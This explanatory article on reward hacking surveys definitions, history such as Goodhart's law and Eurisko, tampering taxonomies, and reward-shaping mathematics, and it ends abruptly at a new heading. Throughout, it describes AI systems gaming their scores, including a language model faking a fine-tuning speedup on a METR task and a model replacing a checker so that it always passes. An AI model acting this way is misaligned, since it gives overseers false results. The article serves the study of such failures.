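# Reward hacking through exploitation of scoring code in games and social media feeds

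## Scores, the programs that compute them, and the machines that maximise them

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine a high score but fails the purpose for which people set up the score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a standard example. OpenAI, an AI company, had trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. The program's boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets every time they reappeared, and collected more points than it could by finishing the race. Comparable things happen in physics simulations and in AI systems that write software. People disagree about whether they also happen in social media feeds, which order posts by the clicks and viewing time each is likely to attract.

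### From a goal to a number

It helps to keep four things apart, using the boat as the example.

1. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants to happen: the boat finishes the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others.
2. The *metric*, or proxy, is the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that these points would reflect success in the race.
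3. The *scoring code* is the program that computes the metric from what happens in the game.
4. The *recorded score* is the number that comes out of the scoring code.

Code computes a game's score, but this is easy to overlook because people talk about the score as if it were simply a fact about the game. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that even the score in a board game must be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors. The boat's points passed through more than one program. OpenAI ran the experiment on Universe, a platform it had built to let AI programs use a computer roughly as a person does, by viewing the pixels on the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The game kept its own count, and Universe had to work out the state of play from the picture because it had no special access to a game's source code.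 OpenAI later cited this screen-reading as a reason Universe was often unreliable.

Only the recorded score reaches the training process. In OpenAI's sample code for Universe, one line handles the whole exchange between player and game. The playing program sends an action, such as a press of the up arrow, and receives an observation of the screen, a number called the reward, a flag that marks the end of the game, and a field for extra information. The designer's idea of a race can affect training only through the reward.

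Researchers can expose the gap between a score and what its designers want by writing two scores for the same task. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, the program trains on a reward, and a separate performance function measures how well it meets the designers' aim. In the environments where the two were designed to differ, standard learning programs did badly on the performance function. The paper treats this result as expected, since the programs had no mechanism for dealing with the mismatch.

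Designers score a stand-in for the goal mostly because the goal itself is hard to write as code. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. People take these conditions for granted, which is why a programmer can leave one out.

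The effort needed to produce a score also matters. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot whose owners care about something like how happy they would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can carry out that inspection for every trial in training. Checking for visible dirt on the floor takes much less effort, and a program can do it the same way each time, but the result doesn't quite match what the owners want.

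Designers also have a reason to score more often than the goal requires. A boat that earned points only at the finish line would have nothing to learn from until it happened to finish. The usual remedy is reward shaping, adding smaller rewards along the way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for large language models (the systems behind chatbots), reports that these rewards can speed up learning, but that each one added is also something new to exploit. Still, OpenAI observes in the same post that describes the boat that imperfect, easily measured proxies often work well.

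### How three kinds of optimiser use a score

An optimiser is any process that searches for behaviour with a higher recorded score. Reinforcement learning, simulated evolution and feed ranking are all optimisers, though they use the score quite differently.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Researchers call the program that learns an agent, and its rule for choosing an action in each situation a policy. A tutorial from the chipmaker NVIDIA describes what this looks like for Atari games such as Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The policy can rest on a neural network that takes in an image of the screen and puts out one number for each available action: do nothing, left, right or fire. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode. If the rewards during an episode are r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, training tries to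 make the average value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

as large as possible over many episodes. (In practice, many methods count later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.)

At first the agent moves almost at random. Occasionally a move to the left sends the ball back into the bricks and scores points. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make "left" more likely when the screen looks similar, and it repeats this over many episodes. Some methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Others estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation (the Q-function) and pick the action with the highest estimate. In both cases, every reward r in the sum is a recorded score, and the intended goal does not appear in it.

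Developers train language models with the same loop. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a version in which the model is the policy. The model writes an output in response to a prompt, an evaluation environment runs that output, and a reward function scores the result. For a programming task, the output is software, and the scoring code may be a set of tests.

Simulated evolution does not track which action earned which points. It starts from a population of candidate designs, scores each one as a whole, drops the low scorers, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the rest. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran a simulation of this kind with imaginary animals in the early 1980s. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that the animals hardly improved when the alterations were random, but improved quickly once rules of thumb guided the changes, so that thicker fur, for example,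 tended to arrive together with a thicker layer of fat. The method of altering copies therefore has a large effect on how fast scores rise, though the score alone still determines which candidates survive.

A feed ranking system scores each post that it could show a particular user. It predicts how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, share it or keep watching, which are recorded actions known as engagement. The system typically multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total. This score is a forecast, whereas a game's score is a tally of things that have already happened, and no agent needs to try out moves. Ranking is still a simple form of maximisation, because it puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

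Users' responses to those top posts can become data for later predictions, so a ranking can influence the data used for later rankings. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar loop in advertising. Suppose a program counts clicks to find out which advertisements are most useful, and displays the popular ones in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, which the program counts as popularity, so an advertisement that had one brief burst of interest becomes permanently dominant.

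### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social researchers knew the weakness of stand-in measures long before anyone trained a program to play a boat-racing game. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how the quantity of money in Britain depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending in 1971. It broke down within a couple of years. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart puts much of the blame on the policy change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits with more attractive interest rates. He also noticed that several such relationships became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its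 preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975: once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. The footnote appears in *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), his paper on Britain's unhappy experience with the new monetary system. The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not his. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of research practice, traces it to a passage on examination performance in a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

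Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of social programmes. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in public decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana, where teaching contractors who were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to questions on it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats Campbell's law and Goodhart's law as independent discoveries and puts Campbell's first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) had said only that Campbell arguably came first.

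Bankers and contractors change what they do because they know a number matters to them, but an optimiser needs no such understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a general failure that applies equally to people and machines, in which somebody uses a metric to improve a system and carries on to the point where further optimisation is useless or harmful. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. The amount of bleach a cleaner uses may ordinarily be a fair guide to how much cleaning gets done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The correlation held only among the behaviours that were common before anyone rewarded bleach use.

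### Eurisko, and a name for the problem

By 1983, Lenat had found a case of reward hacking in his own program, Eurisko, which he described in a paper of the same name. Eurisko searched for new concepts and rules of thumb in fields ranging from mathematics to the design of fleets for a war game. It gave its concepts and rules a "worth" from 0 to 1000, which reflected how useful each had been. One of the first rules that Eurisko generated, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat's group was excited but could not at first see what was so good about the rule, so they watched it run. Whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

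Lenat wanted rules that helped to make discoveries. The metric was credit for discoveries, which the scoring code read from a list of names, and the rule H59 could write to that list. Lenat found this kind of exploit particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually set aside a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. His account is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but it describes both the exploit and a fix that depends on keeping the score out of reach of whatever it measures.

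In 2016 Amodei and colleagues, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed "avoiding reward hacking" among five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. They used the term for cases in which a clever, easy solution formally maximises an objective but defeats the designer's intent. They presented this as a generalisation of "wireheading", an existing term for cases in which an agent interferes with the physical machinery that produces its reward. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind call much the same behaviour "specification gaming".

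The term has since spread from game-playing agents to language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, applies it to exploiting learned reward models, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which a model's output runs, and neglecting any quality that nobody measures. The survey warns against combining these into a single rate because they are distinct mechanisms.

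## What counts as reward hacking, and three ways to exploit a score

Nearly all definitions of reward hacking require both a high recorded score and behaviour that the people who set up the score did not want. They differ in details that determine whether some of the harder cases count as reward hacking.

### Three definitions

Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined reward hacking in terms of the objective function, the formula or program whose output an optimiser tries to maximise. Such a function is open to reward hacking if it has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Krakovna and colleagues (2020) defined specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy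 and Lindner, 2026) applies its definition to single actions by language models. An action counts if it scores highly under an evaluation function and the model's developers or users did not intend it.

Read strictly, "maximizes" would exclude a boat that scores more by circling than by racing normally but falls short of the best possible score. The later definitions require only literal success or a high score. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward, so an error in simulated physics counts as a flaw in the specification. The mention of users in the 2026 definition matters for chatbots because the person typing a request usually had no part in designing the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance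 on the true reward.

None of these definitions limits the term to reinforcement learning, though the formal one assumes a reward function. Amodei and colleagues cite an example from simulated evolution, in which a circuit meant to keep time evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some people use "reward hacking" only for what happens during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function, even after training.

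The narrow and broad uses of "reward hacking" differ on whether it includes a finished language model cheating on a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to speed up a script without changing what it did. The script fine-tuned a model, which means training it a little further. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview simulated fine-tuning by making the script copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post that recounts the case, calls this "task gaming" and reserves "misspecified-reward exploitation" for behaviour that a faulty training reward has reinforced.

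METR uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on tasks. According to a METR footnote, quoted in a reader's comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did bring reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this plausible but not established. A model could also learn to cheat from documents that describe cheating, or training with a sound score could teach it a persistence that leads to cheating on other tasks. The broad usage is convenient, but cheating on a test doesn't show that the model's training score was faulty.

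Reward hacking also doesn't require changing the scoring code. The boat in CoastRunners left the code unchanged. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect reward hacking, treats direct modification of the scoring mechanism as one form among several.

### Does "hacking" imply intent?

The phrase "reward hacking" can suggest a machine that understands what its designers wanted and schemes to get reward instead, because a computer hacker usually knows what a system is for and breaks into it anyway.

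The AI researcher Alex Turner makes a related objection in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Turner argues that the 2016 definition covered two different behaviours. A model might find an unintended "solution" to a task, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into its program, or it might pursue the reward signal for its own sake. In Turner's view, nearly all the reward hacking observed in language models consists of unintended solutions, but the word "reward" makes people think of reward-seeking.

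The definitions of reward hacking refer to behaviour, scores and purposes, and do not require a motive. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error that lets data spill into memory where it does not belong. They write that, from the agent's point of view, this is simply how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in language models, argues that it can arise in otherwise well-behaved models when an imperfect reward is optimised enough. The question of intent hardly makes sense for simulated evolution, because a population of circuit designs has no motives.

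This answers the objection to the definition, though the word is still misleading. Turner also points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that a model's written reasoning may not show which motive led to it. That is a good reason to leave motive out of the definition and investigate it separately.

### Gap, bug and tampering

A score can fail at different points between the world and the recorded number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a notation that helps to locate the failure. In simplified form, it is

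recorded score = f(o(s))

Here s is the actual state of the world, o turns that state into the scoring code's input, and f is the scoring code. If a robot has to collect diamonds, s includes where the diamonds are, o produces a camera picture, and f counts the diamonds in the picture. There are three ways to exploit such a score.

1. A *gap in the metric* exists when o and f work as written but give a high score to states that nobody wanted. The test is whether a correct reading of the rules would award these points. For the boat it would, since CoastRunners does give points for hitting a target again after it reappears.
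2. A *bug in the program* exists when the code does not do what its author meant. The same test now gives the answer no. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An accurate simulation of physics would not have let it collect reward that way.
3. *Tampering* means that the agent changes f, o or the stored score instead of doing the task. The test is whether the agent changed what does the counting. Eurisko's rule H59 did so with the list of discoverers.

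It is best to apply the tampering test first, because an agent can use a bug to tamper with its score. Everitt and colleagues mention an error in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. An agent that used this error to set its own score would be tampering.

Gaps and bugs can be hard to tell apart. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, divides reward hacking into flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment, but calls the line between them fuzzy. In one case, agents were learning to fight small battles in a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. They discovered that if they ran outside the area where the benchmark controlled them, the game's built-in AI took over and fought well on their behalf. The researchers changed the area's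 boundary, so the paper classifies the case as a flaw in the environment. It says the case would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control.

Asking about the rules is better than asking about the repair, because one flaw may have several repairs. But it doesn't fully settle the StarCraft case. If the rule is only "win the battle", the points were legitimate and the metric had a gap, but if it is "these agents must win the battle", the handover was a bug. The answer depends on how much of the designers' purpose we count as part of the rules, since they rarely write all of it down.

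Everitt and colleagues divide tampering by whether the agent interferes with f or with o. *Reward-function tampering* changes the scoring code or its output. It includes interfering with the feedback people use to update the code. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

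*Input tampering* feeds false information to the scoring code without changing the code itself. A self-driving car might find a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. Everitt and colleagues also describe a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

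An agent that shares a camera with the scoring code also blinds itself when it does this, and may lose reward if it needs to see where it is going. That gives it some reason to keep its view accurate, which it would not have if the scoring code used a separate camera.

Some influence on the input is normal, since a robot changes what its camera records whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range of variation that the designers intended, which brings the designers' intentions back into the definition. This can be awkward to apply, as with a simulated robot hand trained on the judgments of people who watched it on video and decided whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to hold it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey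 that sorts exploits by where they occur, puts "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as rewriting tests and tampering with rewards. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the hand as a problem of inaccurate human feedback. A gap in the metric seems the better description, because the hand moved only itself, as it was free to do, and one camera angle gave too little evidence of a grasp.

Authors also differ on how tampering relates to the wider term. Everitt and colleagues exclude ordinary gaming of a reward function from "reward tampering", whereas Amodei and colleagues include tampering in reward hacking, and Krakovna and colleagues include it in specification gaming. These positions are compatible if tampering is one kind of reward hacking. User tampering, in which a recommender raises its future score by changing what its users want or believe, would extend tampering from computers to people.

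The three kinds require different evidence and different repairs. Tampering with code can leave a visible trace. In one example in *RH-Detect*, a model solving a number puzzle replaces the checking function with one that always reports a pass. *Countdown-Code* uses a similar puzzle, where comparing the files before and after the model's work catches the hack. That comparison would not catch the boat's exploit, because the game's code doesn't change. Somebody has to watch the race and then change what the game rewards.

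For studies that report how often models hack, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends stating whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### Behaviour that only resembles reward hacking

A trained agent can do the wrong thing without exploiting its score. In CoinRun, a video game used in research, a character starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and 0 for anything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often avoided the obstacles skilfully but missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

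This is goal misgeneralisation. The score was right in training, but an agent that had learned "get the coin" scored the same as one that had learned "go right". Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction from reward hacking in a series of posts on causal models of AI. They say that in misgeneralisation a system extends possibly correct feedback in an unintended way, while in reward hacking the objective itself is at fault. The recorded score usually shows which has happened. A reward hacker scores well while failing the intended goal, but the CoinRun agent gets nothing when it misses the coin.

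*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an even clearer example. An agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they classify as a failure of capability. As with reward hacking, the definition does not require an inner "desire" for the wrong goal.

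An optimiser can also get stuck during training, settling on a mediocre strategy because every small change makes the score worse. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, a stuck agent has failed even by the metric, because the search has not found a better-scoring strategy that exists.

A bug exploit can also be a dead end, as in an OpenAI experiment with the building game Minecraft that Dharna and colleagues recount. Clicking on an item in the game's recipe book and quickly closing the inventory could make the item appear in the inventory, although the player had never made it. The item was useless, but the reward function recorded it as obtained. Agents learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, but then could not build the wooden pickaxe, which requires a real table, so they lost all the later rewards. Agents that had first learned from recordings of the opening minutes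 of human games avoided this dead end. Once an agent can reach the later rewards often enough, the trick lowers its total score.

Exploiting an opponent's weakness is not normally reward hacking, because in a contest the designer normally wants the agent to win. Dharna and colleagues list several such cases as examples of strong play. For example, agents trained with a method called M-FOS found extortion strategies for repeated games, which secure an outsized share of the gains from cooperation and which human theorists had identified only recently. It would be reward hacking if the designer wanted a skill that worked against everyone and the agent had only memorised one opponent's peculiar mistake, because the score would then leave out part of the goal.

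An unfamiliar strategy isn't a sign of hacking either. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that some professionals thought might be the operator's mistake. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, and players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and say they have no objective way to separate desirable surprises from undesirable ones. The distinction is fairly easy to make in Go because the score, a win or a loss, captures the goal almost completely, but it gets harder when designers can't say exactly what they want.

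### Breakout, speedrunning and a reversed sign

DeepMind's program for Atari games learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall of bricks in Breakout and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and destroyed brick after brick. This is a valid strategy, because the game awards points for breaking bricks, and good human players do the same thing. It would exploit a gap in the metric only if someone were using Breakout to teach precise control of the paddle, because the ball keeps breaking bricks without the paddle while it is behind the wall.

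Whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking can depend on what the researcher wants from the score, so anyone who applies the label should be able to name that purpose. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent succeeds through a loophole. A loophole is even a good sign, since it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to raise its score. By that standard the circling boat succeeded, but it failed at racing, which OpenAI had chosen the game to measure.

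Human speedrunners compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, and some use glitches to pass through walls or jump straight to the closing credits. The game's designers wanted people to play through the levels, so relative to that goal, such a run exploits a bug. But speedrunning communities often have separate categories for runs with and without glitches. Where glitches are allowed, the goal is the fastest finish by any available means, and the runner has achieved it. In a glitchless category the same run would be cheating, even though the runner's knowledge and intentions are the same.

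The last case had no loophole at all. OpenAI researchers described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), their work on adjusting the language model GPT-2 to suit human judgements. In one task, people compared possible continuations of a text and chose the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative. A reward model learned to predict these choices and gave each continuation a score r. The researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. The full reward was therefore

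r − β × KL

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Then a change to the code reversed the sign of this full reward. That alone would have turned it into −r + β × KL, which pays the model for drifting away from ordinary text and would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training went on subtracting it. The resulting reward was

−r − β × KL

so the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while the training ran and discovered the problem when it had finished.

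Taken literally, the 2020 and 2026 definitions both cover the sign error, because the model's output scored highly under the program as it stood and nobody intended that output. The test for a bug gives the same result, since a correct reading of the labelling instructions would never have rewarded such text. But an exploit normally gets around a score that also rewards honest work, and here honest work lost points. The model had no shortcut to find, because the most direct way to raise the score was also the worst possible behaviour. The "clever" and "easy" solutions that Amodei and colleagues describe presuppose a harder, intended solution that would also have scored well. It is more accurate to call the sign error a bug that reversed the goal, and to keep "reward hacking" for cases where the intended behaviour could still have earned a good score.

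## Why a maximiser finds the flaw in a score

A score can reward the intended behaviour and still give more points for something else. An optimiser maximises the total, so whether a boat races or circles depends on which earns more points, and the score's designer may never have compared the two.

### A loop that outscores the race

Consider an imaginary boat game, with invented numbers. Finishing the course takes 600 steps, pays 600 points and ends the episode. Near the start is a ring of targets that keep reappearing, and one lap of the ring takes 20 steps and pays 30 points. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, a boat that never leaves the ring completes 50 laps and earns

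50 × 30 = 1,500 points.

In a 1,000-step episode, circling earns the boat 900 more points than racing. A designer who notices this might add a bonus for finishing, and any bonus over 900 points makes racing score higher. But a longer episode needs a larger bonus. In 2,000 steps the boat can earn 3,000 points by circling, so the bonus has to exceed 2,400. For an episode of T steps it has to exceed 1.5 × T − 600, so no fixed bonus is enough for every T.

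Even in the 1,000-step game, the bonus doesn't produce a proper race. The boat can circle for 400 steps, collect 600 points, and then finish the course in the remaining 600 steps. This scores 600 points more than racing immediately, however large the bonus.

Deducting points for time works better. At 3 points per step, racing loses 1,200 points overall and circling for 1,000 steps loses 1,500, and circling loses even more in a longer episode. But if the boat can also end an episode by crashing, the highest-scoring strategy is to crash immediately.

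The designer could instead reward each target only once, which removes the loop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. Bonuses that repeat at every step are a more direct problem, because an agent can score higher by prolonging an episode than by finishing it.

Discounting makes the loop even more attractive. Many training methods multiply a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 600 steps away counts for about 0.0024 of a point now. At the start of the episode, the prize for finishing is therefore worth about 1.4 points, and circling is worth about 135. The finishing bonus would have to be more than 55,000 points for finishing to be worth more than circling.

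Even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent from reaching its final goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent receives a large reward M for reaching the final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state with little reward. If the proxy gives even M/20 for being at a useful halfway point, the policy with the highest average reward stays there permanently.

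### Extra rewards that cancel out over a loop

Loops like this can get into a score through reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ (phi), which gives every state s of the game a number, usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

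γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show the idea with a short row of states leading to a goal. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain a point each time it goes back and forth. A simulated bicycle once circled for much the same reason. Klassen then gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with no discounting (γ = 1). A step forward still adds 3 points, but a step back now takes 3 away, so going back and forth loses 2 points.

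The same cancellation happens on any path. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With discounting, its extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything collapses except the two ends:

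γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as γⁿ does, provided the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, designers set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the extra reward totals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

No policy can therefore raise its total by looping. Without discounting, the extra rewards around a loop add up to exactly zero. With discounting, they can leave a small remainder, and single steps can bring large rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considers it too strong to say that a loop generates no shaping reward. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may change which policy is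 best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping cannot repair a base reward that is wrong. Suppose the designer of the imaginary boat game adds a potential for progress along the course, without discounting and with zero potential at the end of every episode. Racing now earns 600 − Φ(s₀) and circling earns 1,500 − Φ(s₀), so circling still earns 900 more. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged whether or not the potential is good. The designer could remove the 30 points per lap from the base reward and reward the targets through differences in potential, but would first have to realise that the targets were meant as hints and finishing was the task.

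The guarantee also concerns which policy is best, and an agent may never learn that policy. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids through a single gap in a wall or a strip of lava. One bonus rewarded every move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. No agent learned the task in the 20 runs with this bonus, and the trained agents moved in loops in nearly every episode. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar put the same distances into potential form, agents in 17 of 20 runs reached the goal at least a tenth of the time.

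Correct shaping had side effects too. Every state that ends an episode, including lava, must have zero potential. All other states had negative potentials in this experiment, so stepping into lava halfway along the route brought an immediate extra reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The difference cancels out over a whole episode, but early in training, 53% of episodes with this potential ended in lava, against 23% without shaping. With a different potential and a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation for the loops, but it did not account for them, and they did not identify the cause.

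### When raising one reward lowers another

Shaping deals with extra rewards on top of a base reward that is already right. Skalse and colleagues asked the harder question of when a designer can safely replace the right reward with a proxy. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the proxy, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total that a policy π earns under each. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

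J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. Any increase in its score means at least one more of those rooms is clean, and the owner can lose at most a clean kitchen in exchange, so the total number of clean rooms cannot fall.

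This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. The coin-tossing policy averages half a point under both rewards. The kitchen policy scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

The general proof rests on the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be a policy's visit count, the average number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

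J = the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions.

For the boat, this means multiplying the number of target hits by the points for each hit and adding the other rewards. We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. J is linear in those coordinates, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction, which depends only on the reward. Visit counts have to satisfy some constraints, so the only directions that matter are those in which a change of policy can move the point.

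Let u₁ and u₂ be these directions for the true reward and the proxy, each an arrow of length 1. If they differ, consider a small move along u₁ − u₂. It changes the true total in proportion to

u₁ · (u₁ − u₂) = 1 − u₁ · u₂,

which is positive, because the dot product of two different arrows of length 1 is always less than 1. It changes the proxy total in proportion to

u₂ · (u₁ − u₂) = u₁ · u₂ − 1,

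which is negative. One total rises while the other falls, so the pair is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar picture to extend the result to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

That small move is possible if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy one can adjust slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The theorem also makes exceptions for trivial and equivalent rewards. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if they all earn the same total, in which case it has no direction u. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the same order. The theorem is that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.

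Summaries tend to omit the exception for equivalent rewards. Even in their abstract, Skalse and colleagues write that, across all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Taken literally, this is wrong. Doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change how it ranks policies, so the original and changed rewards are not a hackable pair.

Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the policies within some small margin of the best total contain an open set, as do the policies that are nearly free of randomness. With a finite set of policies, however, any true reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. On a line, the only possible moves are in two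 opposite directions, so two non-trivial rewards must either agree everywhere or conflict.

### From "exists" to "will happen"

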